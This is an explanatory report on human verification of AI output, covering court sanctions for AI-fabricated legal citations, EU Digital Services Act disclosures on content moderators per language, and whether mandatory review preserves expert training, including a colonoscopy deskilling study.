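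Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check closely, but it worked better when lawyers had to visit a separate website to use AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found even the proofreading tool Grammarly among the products involved in incidents up to December 2025. The guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. She might not have thought she had anything to disclose. If every lawyer discloses AI use to be safe, disclosure no longer helps a judge decide what to check.

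The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate in November 2023 and dropped the idea the following June. In a 2026 sanctions case it again saw no need for a special rule, because it could already discipline lawyers under appellate rules and its inherent authority, according to My Construction Expert's *Fifth Circuit Explains How (Not) to Use AI in Briefing*. A state court system, apparently Florida's, did add a requirement in 2026. Filings there must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. That wording applies whether or not a lawyer used AI, so lawyers don't have to work out which of their software contains it.

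### Ayinde and the people who run law firms

England's High Court decided two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (Sharp, 2025), and it considered more than just the lawyers who had made the mistakes.

In the first, a very junior barrister cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. She also wrote that a statute required the council to house him while it reviewed his case, when the statute only allowed this. She denied using AI. The law centre that had hired her, a charity with few staff and many cases, didn't check barristers' citations.

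In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, the solicitor relied on research by his client, who had used public AI tools. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. Many of the real cases didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the point they were cited for. One invented decision was attributed to the judge hearing the application.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The judges gave little weight to the possibility that the barrister lacked access to paid databases, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or visited a law library. They accepted that the law centre was overstretched,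 but said this could make professional standards more important.

A shortage of staff is therefore a poor excuse for an unchecked filing in England. The court also told leaders of the profession, including managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share), to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers comply. Lawyers can expect judges in later hearings of this kind to ask whether those leaders did so. The court said that publishing guidance isn't enough on its own, but it didn't specify any measures, such as a second reader or a minimum time for checking.

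The court did not start contempt proceedings but referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators. It also asked the Bar's regulator to consider whether the barrister's supervisors had trained her properly and given her suitable work. The law centre's head has since told his colleagues to check every barrister's citations, which adds work for staff who were already short of time.

AI policies and training can protect a law firm from sanctions without preventing errors in its filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with an AI policy and over 200 trained staff. After learning that quotations in his filing were false, he filed a correction that removed only the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm was not sanctioned.

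### The appeals courts in 2026

The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief and hadn't verified it. She had also given the court evasive answers, and the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for more than 24 fake citations and for others that lacked the quoted words or didn't support the argument, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The court's April decision in *United States v. Farris* involved a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's publisher. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the court's view that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions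 they submit", whatever tools they use. A lawyer who confirms that a case exists but misstates its holding would breach that duty.

In June, the Ninth Circuit went further in *Lnu v. Blanche*. According to Vaquill, it fined lawyers $2,500 each, imposed a six-month suspension from practice before the court, and made their firm certify its filings for two years. Requiring certification would add little for most lawyers, but it makes more sense for a firm that has already failed to check its filings.

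Each lawyer who signs a filing must verify it, even when several lawyers share the case. In February, a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several members of a patent owner's legal team for signing briefs that contained invented and misrepresented legal authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026). Having more lawyers sign a brief adds protection only if they have read the cases it cites.

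### The number of cases and the usual penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of these cases. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 206 entries in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

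Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted on 12 October, 885 were from people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers.

The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the trend, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. His list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the quarter to date, so he must still be adding older decisions. The list also can't include false citations that nobody noticed.

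Penalties are usually modest. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. These payments include opponents' legal costs as well as fines. The largest, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was $110,204. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 entries.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts imposed harsher sanctions, barring a lawyer from representing his clients in the case and ordering him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

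### People who have no lawyer

Rule 11 also applies to people who sign their own court papers. *Pro Se Litigants* (1993) explains that the committee that revised the rule in 1983 deliberately included them under the same objective standard. Judges can consider these litigants' circumstances when deciding what inquiry was reasonable.

The duty made some sense when people without legal training wrote their own arguments, because their briefs usually looked amateur. A tenant facing eviction can now use AI to produce a polished brief with 30 citations, and the rule makes her responsible for reviewing it, though she couldn't have written it and may not fully understand it. She can check whether the cases exist, but she may not be able to tell a court's holding from a passing remark or know that a later case changed the law.

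A fine won't give her that ability, and banning AI might leave her with no help at all. Hicks notes that people often use these tools because they can't get a lawyer. In Britain, the Guardian report found that most errors came from unrepresented people, often in employment tribunals, where many workers argue their own cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected British cases by late October.

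The checking then falls to the opponent's lawyers and the court. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers were the first to report that they couldn't find the cited cases, and in *Al-Haroun* a judicial assistant compiled the schedule of 45 citations. The opponent may have to pay for several hours of a lawyer's time to answer a document that took minutes to generate, and may never recover the money if the person who filed it has none. If neither side has a lawyer, as can happen in a family dispute, the judge may be the only person competent to check the filings.

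### Three levels of checking

A reviewer can check whether a cited case exists, whether it says what the brief claims, and whether the argument is sound. The table gives rough estimates, not measurements, of how long each check would take for a brief with 30 citations. A complicated case could take much longer.

| Check | Who or what can do it | Time for 30 citations |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A database tool, or anyone who can look up a citation | 10 minutes with a tool that reads the whole brief, or 30 to 60 minutes one at a time |
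| It says what the brief claims, and is still good law | A junior lawyer who reads the relevant passages, with a database that tracks later decisions | 2.5 to 5 hours |
| The argument is sound | An experienced lawyer who knows the client and the case | 2 to 4 hours |

Checking that a case exists costs little. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a free page for looking up single citations and a service for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented, because a real decision may be missing from the database. A person must also check that the case name matches the citation. In *Mata*, ChatGPT gave an invented airline case the citation of a real, unrelated decision.

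Checking only whether each case exists would have flagged 18 of the 45 citations in *Al-Haroun* and passed the other 27, many of which were also wrong. To catch those, someone has to open each case and read enough of it to judge whether it supports the sentence in the brief. The estimate allows five to ten minutes per citation, including checking whether a later decision overturned the case. A junior lawyer can do this if firms still train juniors to read cases closely. AI can speed it up by finding the relevant passage, but a lawyer who accepts the AI's interpretation of that passage is still relying on unchecked AI output.

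The hardest errors to catch may be ones that don't affect the citations. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A junior lawyer who checks each sentence against its source won't notice that an argument is missing. Noticing that probably requires knowing what the client wants and how the dispute has developed.

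Courts mostly sanction lawyers for failing the easiest check, which is whether a cited case exists. Fabricated citations were the most common type of error in Social Science Space's analysis, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That may be because it is easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that a lawyer has misread it. As tools remove invented cases, courts could see fewer obvious failures even if nobody reads the remaining citations more carefully.

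### Whether checking cancels the time saved

All three checks together would take roughly 5 to 10 hours. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar in Auckland, argued in 2025 that lawyers often get little net benefit from AI because they must verify its output manually. He called this the "verification-value paradox".

Suppose a lawyer would need 16 hours to research and write the brief herself, but only one hour to produce a draft with AI. (These figures are invented.) If she spends 5 to 10 hours checking the draft, she still saves 5 to 10 hours. But a lawyer who does her own research also learns which cases help the other side and which arguments she has left out. If she needs another five hours to learn this, she saves at most five hours and possibly none.

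Her firm's costs could rise even if total hours fall, because juniors do much of the drafting but only a senior lawyer can judge the whole argument. Replacing ten hours of a junior's time at $200 an hour with four hours of a partner's at $600 would cost the firm $400 more.

The best reply is that careful firms already check briefs written by people. As Sharp pointed out, a partner who signs a trainee's work has the same responsibility for it, so only the additional checking counts against AI. Confirming that a case supports a point is also usually faster than finding the case. Lawyers can also use AI for work in which errors do little harm or are easy to see, such as suggesting questions for a witness or shortening a paragraph they wrote themselves.

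On this view, AI saves a lot of time for a lawyer who knows the field well enough to spot odd-looking citations at once. It saves much less for someone like Schwartz, working on an unfamiliar subject, although he has the most reason to want help. The time saved may also look larger than it is, because a lawyer who skips the checks leaves some of that work to others. According to AFP, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that such errors waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money.

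As AI becomes more accurate, lawyers find fewer errors by checking its citations, but they still have a duty to check. If one citation in 100 is wrong and the errors are independent, about 26% of 30-citation briefs contain at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, only 3% do, and a firm would have to check about 34 briefs to find one with an error. Reading the cited cases takes an estimated 2.5 to 5 hours per brief, or 85 to 170 hours for 34 briefs. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost at least $17,000, compared with a median penalty of $3,000. A firm that considered only the fines would have good reason to stop reading the cases, though a client could still lose because of a wrong citation.

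## Content moderators and languages under the EU Digital Services Act

Content moderators decide whether posts and accounts break the law or a platform's rules. Unlike lawyers, who can lose their licence for signing an unchecked filing, moderators are not licensed. Moderation also involves far more decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large platforms sent to a public EU database for the second half of 2025. Software made many of those decisions alone.

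The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets each company choose how many moderators to employ, but it requires the largest platforms to publish how many they have for each official EU language. Regulators and the public can then see which languages have few or none.

### What platforms must do and what they must disclose

A platform may remove a post automatically. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Act doesn't define "qualified", and "supervision" could mean that a person reads every complaint or that a manager checks a sample of an automated system's decisions.

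TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month from EU users in late 2025. If all 3,674 of its EU moderators had done nothing but handle complaints, each would have had about 33 per working day, or 15 minutes for each one. TikTok therefore has a strong reason to prefer the looser reading.

The other duties concern disclosure. Article 15 requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Under Article 42, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. They must state the human resources they dedicate to moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language", in the words of Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*. DFRLab's *Learning more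 about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) adds that they must describe moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support.

None of these articles sets a minimum number of moderators. A platform with no Danish-speaking moderators can comply with Article 42 by reporting that it has none. The Platform Work Directive does require "sufficient" staff.

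Another part of the Act could push platforms to hire moderators. The largest platforms must assess and act against the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. The assessment must consider regional and linguistic aspects, and the Act lists moderation resources among the things a platform may need to change. The Commission could therefore argue that a platform with no Estonian-speaking moderators has neglected a risk in Estonia, though it would first have to show that the risk was serious.

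### Moderators for seven languages

Platforms used to choose their own format for these reports, which made them hard to compare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, and the first reports to use them, covering July to December 2025, appeared in February 2026. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, compiled this table's figures in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026).

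| Language | Facebook and Instagram (shared staff) | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 308 | 1,321 | 1,088 | 3,543 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 43 | 316 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 36 | 533 |
| Italian | 433 | 234 | 1 | 255 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 0 | 24 |
| Estonian | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total moderators | 7,704 | 3,674 | 1,059 | Not given |

None of the eight platforms the centre examined has moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Pinterest covers eight and X covers nine. Only Facebook and Instagram list a Maltese speaker, and they list the same person because they share staff.

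Larger countries need more moderators, so it is fairer to compare the number of moderators per user. TikTok had 22.8 million monthly users in Italy in late 2024, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), and 1.5 million in Denmark a year later.

- Italian: 234 ÷ 22.8 = about 10 moderators per million users
- Danish: 11 ÷ 1.5 = about 7 moderators per million users

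If TikTok grew as fast in Italy as in the EU as a whole, the Italian figure for late 2025 is closer to 9, and the gap is smaller than it appears in the raw numbers. Platforms differ much more. For example, Snapchat has 21 Danish-speaking moderators per million users in Denmark, while X has none.

Small languages would be worse off even with the same ratio of moderators to users, because constant cover takes the same minimum staff however few people use the app. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time employees, even before holidays. TikTok's four Estonian speakers are too few for this, so a threat posted in Estonian at night may have to wait until morning or depend on software.

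*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used earlier DSA reports to compare the number of moderators with the amount people post, and found substantial differences between languages. On X, one moderator covered Bulgarian, with about 92,000 posts a day, while Italian had a similar number of moderators and 78 times as many posts, according to The Media Leader. Nobody can read even 92,000 posts a day, so that moderator sees only what users report or software selects. YouTube did better, with more moderators relative to content in most of the languages it covered than in English.

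### Why the figures are hard to compare

The 2,961 Spanish speakers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, don't all moderate content from Spain. Trujillo and colleagues note that Meta also uses its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU, presumably including Latin America. The table understates the number of English speakers at Meta, because the 308 it lists correspond to the 4% of moderators who work exclusively in English, while Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in it.

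A moderator who speaks Danish, Swedish and English may appear under all three languages, so the counts for each language can't be added up to get the total number of moderators. Trujillo and colleagues also found an error at X, which listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total.

Some moderators have no assigned language, because they can recognise nudity or a copied film without understanding the words. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. TikTok's figures for the 24 official languages add up to 3,202, so at least 472 of its moderators aren't counted under any of them.

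The most serious omission is working time. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that the templates don't require platforms to report how many hours a moderator works, so someone who reviews Danish posts for three hours a month can count the same as a full-time employee. Several companies also outsource moderation, and it isn't always clear who is responsible for a decision. Platforms report complaints and moderation decisions for the EU as a whole, not by language, so it is impossible to calculate the caseload of a Danish-speaking moderator, the most useful figure for finding overworked reviewers.

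### What is known about errors in each language

The largest platforms must also break down the accuracy of their automated systems by official EU language. This could show where software needs human help most, but few platforms did it properly in the first harmonised reports. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, while Pinterest gave figures by neither language nor country. Trujillo and colleagues give contradictory accounts of what LinkedIn reported. Country figures are a poor substitute in Belgium, which has three official languages, or in Estonia, where many people speak Russian.

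The overall figures that platforms reported can be misleading. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% and precision of 96%, but recall of only 52%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone, so it is bound to look high when most posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate.

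YouTube reported almost exactly this combination for users' content, with accuracy of 98.9% and recall of 0.15%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the system missed nearly everything it was meant to detect. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated them in an unusual way, but the Commission can't regulate error rates that nobody can interpret.

Other research gives reasons to expect more mistakes in small languages. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that the usual design of language models suits English and neglects languages with complex word forms or speakers who mix languages, and that collecting more data wouldn't be enough to fix this. The paper concerns languages of the Global South and doesn't measure errors in Estonian or Hungarian, but both also have complex word forms.

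Translating posts into English isn't a reliable solution either. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* showed people posts in Mandarin and in English translation and asked whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. A platform that gives English-speaking reviewers a translation tool may therefore nominally cover every language while those reviewers misjudge what people meant.

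Meta's figures suggest which moderation work still depends on people. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of posts removed in the EU between January and June 2025 and how many of those were removed by software.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
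| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

Software removed 81% of the posts overall, mainly because there is so much spam. People made most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where the meaning of a sentence can depend on who wrote it, to whom and after what event. Meta also says that people review every notice of illegal content that users submit under the DSA, except duplicates, to which it applies the original human decision. Users submitted about 654,000 of these notices on Facebook in those six months. An overall automation rate can therefore make moderators seem less necessary than they are.

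### Fewer moderators, more automation

TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff by 41% since early 2024 while gaining users. The table combines figures from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), The Star, Social Media Today and the Danish centre.

| Period | EU moderators | Monthly EU users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | 150 million | 42 |
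| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 159 million | 37 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 21 |
| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 |

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads that broke its rules, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok added 64 moderators in that period, so its moderator cuts seem to have stopped for now.

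Small languages had few moderators to begin with, and the numbers fell further. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the number of Estonian-speaking moderators fell from six to four and the number of Croatian speakers from eight to seven. The number of Danish speakers fell more sharply, from 27 in 2023 to 11 in 2025. The Danish centre finds this especially worrying because it estimates that children aged 8 to 17 account for 43% of the time Danes spend on TikTok.

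Headcounts alone don't prove that AI replaced these people, because a company can move work to contractors or moderate less. TikTok's plans in Berlin are more direct evidence. In 2025 the company decided to close a moderation team of about 150 people there and hand the work to AI and outside contractors, and members of the German union ver.di went on strike.

The same year, a contractor in Barcelona that moderated content for Meta announced about 2,000 redundancies after losing the work. Meta said it was moving the work to other locations, so those job losses shouldn't all be attributed to automation. X reported 2,294 EU moderators in its first DSA report in 2023, according to the Daily Dot, and 1,059 in late 2025.

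Meta has also reduced the need for moderators by changing its rules. The Danish centre cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell 74% during 2025, after Meta relaxed its policies. A platform short of moderators can permit more posts, just as an insurer short of physicians can approve more requests. The platform must still act on illegal content once someone reports it, but most of its moderation enforces its own rules.

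### The arguments over replacing moderators

The companies have a good case for automating part of this work. Software doesn't get tired, and it can recognise a known terrorist video within seconds of someone uploading a copy. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of decisions in the DSA database, found that automated moderation was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement. Platforms can also check their systems before relying on them. X, for example, says that people review a statistically significant sample of an algorithm's decisions before launch.

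Automation also spares people from seeing violent and abusive material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said that watching such material had damaged their mental health. A union that wants to protect moderators has to take this seriously, because keeping every job would mean that people continue to watch this material.

Unions such as ver.di reply that the companies are removing experienced people before software can do their work, and that users' safety will suffer. Pointing to spam filters and matching tools doesn't answer that objection, since the dispute is mainly about hate, threats and bullying. Uniformity can also be a weakness, because a system that misreads a Croatian insult will misread it consistently. *Trading nuance for scale?* found that 99% of decisions applied identically across the EU and its close partners, although each country's law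 helps determine what is illegal there.

The software is often trained on moderators' decisions, as the Danish centre notes. If a company dismisses its few Estonian speakers, it loses their reviews, examples from which the software could learn Estonian, and the people best placed to notice that the software has got worse. A similar cut would usually do less harm in English, because there is plenty of other training material and many people can check the results.

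The strongest position is probably between these two. Platforms should automate the removal of spam and known abuse images, which would spare moderators much harm. They could use the savings to hire people for languages and subjects that software handles poorly, though the DSA doesn't require this.

### Complaints and the Commission's response

Complaints offer some evidence of how good the original decisions were. The Danish centre gives these monthly averages for the EU in late 2025.

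| Platform | Complaints per month | Led to a reversal | Led to no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | None |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | None |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | None |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 71% |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 6% |

TikTok reversed about 1.16 million decisions a month, which equals less than 3% of the moderation decisions it took on its own initiative. People with a strong case are more likely to complain, so the reversal rate among complaints probably overstates the error rate among all decisions. X has the lowest reversal rate mainly because most complaints led to no decision, for example because the user withdrew them. About 20% of the complaints it did decide led to a reversal.

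A high reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were careless or that the staff who handle complaints are doing their job. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside court, which provides a partial check. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often platforms get ordinary complaints wrong.

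The Commission has used the staffing reports at least once. In May 2024 it demanded information from X after the company's second report showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. There is no minimum staffing rule, but the Commission could ask how the cuts affected the risks that X has to control. Without the reports, it might not have known about the cuts.

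In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. One concern was that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram apparently couldn't explain their case or add evidence. Even a qualified reviewer can do little with such an appeal. The reviewer might need the user to explain, for example, that they quoted a racist slogan to condemn it. Meta had the right to respond before any final decision.

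It is unclear whether publishing moderator numbers makes companies hire more moderators. After the Danish centre first compared platforms in 2024, Snapchat increased its Danish-speaking moderators from 15 to 56, but it may have had other reasons. TikTok cut its number by more than half despite the same publicity, and Pinterest went from one to none. Meta raised its reported figure for late 2023 from six to 25 in an updated report, which improved its place in the comparison but did not require new hires.

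Disclosure could work better if the reports included hours worked and the number of cases in each language. With only a headcount, TikTok can say that four people are enough for Estonian, and an official in Tallinn has no workload figures to check that against. If the official could see that those four people had handled, say, 40,000 Estonian posts in a month, they could ask TikTok how it was done.

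### A skill that no licence certifies

Platforms may count only moderators with sufficient command of a language, which the new rules set at B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale. Someone at that level can follow an argument about a familiar subject but may miss sarcasm, dialect or an insult that looks like an ordinary word.

A native speaker can also lack the necessary knowledge. A German speaker from Hamburg may not recognise an Austrian politician's nickname or know which slogans Austrian law prohibits. Moderators also need to keep learning new code words, which people invent to avoid having their posts removed. A five-year-old language certificate doesn't show that a moderator knows current slang, and a law degree wouldn't help much with this.

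Experts with local knowledge often disagree with platforms. Between January 2023 and June 2024, experts in a project that involved the IT University of Copenhagen reported 1,130 posts and comments to Facebook, X and TikTok as illegal hate speech. The platforms removed 247 of them, or 22%, according to the Danish centre. The experts may have been wrong about some of the posts, and the platforms may have understood others but decided to leave them up. Still, the difference is large enough to justify testing who is right.

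A regulator could do that without creating a licence. It could ask a panel of lawyers and native speakers from each country to agree on the correct decision for a few hundred real posts, then give the same posts to a platform's moderators and software. Everyone who reads cervical smears in the United States already takes a test of this kind every year. The panel would have to replace the posts often and leave out any its members couldn't agree on.

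## Whether mandatory review keeps training alive or creates checking-only jobs

A platform that loses its Estonian-speaking moderators can look for others, because people learn Estonian at home, but an American radiologist needs about nine years of medical school and hospital training after college. A law that requires qualified reviewers therefore depends on choices that students, employers and governments made years earlier, and those choices may change once machines do much of the work.

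### Three predictions

Optimists expect the legal duty to sustain training. As long as a physician must interpret every mammogram, clinics have to buy physicians' time, however good the software becomes. That supports radiologists' pay and status, so students keep choosing the specialty and hospitals keep a reason to teach it. Without the duty, demand for new radiologists could collapse as soon as the software looked good enough. If someone then discovered a serious flaw in it, few people might still be able to read the images alone. Optimists see the duty as insurance against this, even though some of the human work it requires may turn out to be unnecessary.

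Pessimists reply that the duty uses up experts without replacing them. Today's reviewers learned by doing routine work, such as drafting simple contracts or reading thousands of normal scans. Once machines do that work, an employer still needs a qualified person to approve the output, but it can recruit someone who trained before the work was automated. The duty doesn't require the employer to pay for training that person's successor, and teaching a trainee would take up an experienced reviewer's time. The job becomes checking only, with reviewers approving or correcting machine output and getting little practice in the underlying work. The employer can comply for decades, until the last well-trained reviewers retire.

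A more cynical prediction is that the review requirement won't last long enough to matter. When reviewers run short, lawmakers face pressure to postpone the rule, widen the definition of a qualified person or let each reviewer handle more cases. Students who expect this have little reason to spend ten years learning a skill that lawmakers can easily make optional.

All three could be true of the same profession at different times. Employers might raise pay to compete for existing experts but train nobody, until the shortage leads lawmakers to relax the rule. The outcome depends largely on what reviewers must do to stay qualified and who pays to train new ones.

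### Recent practice, or a title and a signature

The law requires some professionals to keep in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rules for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators. The table compares these rules with two duties from earlier sections.

| Reviewer or operator | What keeps the person qualified | Does the rule require doing the work? |
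|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who signs a court filing | A licence and a general duty of competence | No |
| Physician who reads mammograms | 960 examinations in 24 months | Yes, but examinations read with AI count |
| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | Yes, though only a few times |
| Reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and an annual operating test | Yes |

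A reactor operator who misses the required shifts must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duties, but a lawyer could spend ten years approving AI drafts and keep her licence. The optimists' prediction that mandatory review will keep training alive is therefore more plausible for reactor operators than for lawyers.

Even a strict practice rule maintains skill only in people who already have it, because it doesn't require anyone to take on a trainee. It also works only if someone measures the right kind of practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often because it was concerned that constant automation was weakening their skills. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

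### Who pays for a trainee who may leave

Suppose a firm spends €60,000 a year for three years on a trainee's pay and supervision. Before AI, the trainee does routine work worth €50,000 a year. Once AI can do most of that work, the trainee's contribution is worth only €15,000. A qualified reviewer then earns the firm €20,000 a year more than their pay, or €200,000 over ten years, but half of new reviewers leave for a rival as soon as they qualify. (All these figures are invented.)

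| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of training one person | €30,000 | €135,000 |
| Average return to the firm that trains them | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Average return to all employers together | €200,000 | €200,000 |

After AI is introduced, the firm that provides the training loses an average of €35,000 on each trainee, although employers as a group would gain €65,000. Each firm would therefore do better to wait for another firm to do the training.

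A review mandate doesn't obviously solve this. It makes qualified reviewers more valuable, but employers competing for them bid up their pay, so much of the gain goes to the reviewer rather than the firm that trained them. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that workers pay for portable skills themselves by accepting low wages while they train. In the example, a trainee would have to give up about €12,000 a year for the firm to break even. People will accept that if they trust that demand for the skill will last, so the optimists' case depends on trainees expecting lawmakers to keep the rule.

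Governments can also pay for training. Medicare is the largest public funder of hospital training for American doctors, which helps explain why radiology is the optimists' best example. But in 1997 Congress capped the number of training places Medicare supports, and it has added few since. A mandate can therefore increase demand for radiologists without increasing the public money available to train them.

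### Whether experts lose skill: the colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on whether experts get worse when AI helps them. A doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

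*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

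| Examinations without AI | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

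*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the published objections to the Polish study: the patients differed between the two periods, the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and the secondary outcomes didn't fall significantly. The last objection is weak for adenomas per examination, because they fell by about a fifth, much like the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which didn't fall at all.

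Even with AI running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although chance could account for the difference. Budzyń and colleagues think AI may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. Alternatively, something else, such as different patients or busier doctors, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Their total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

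Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors kept their skill and might quickly regain their focus.

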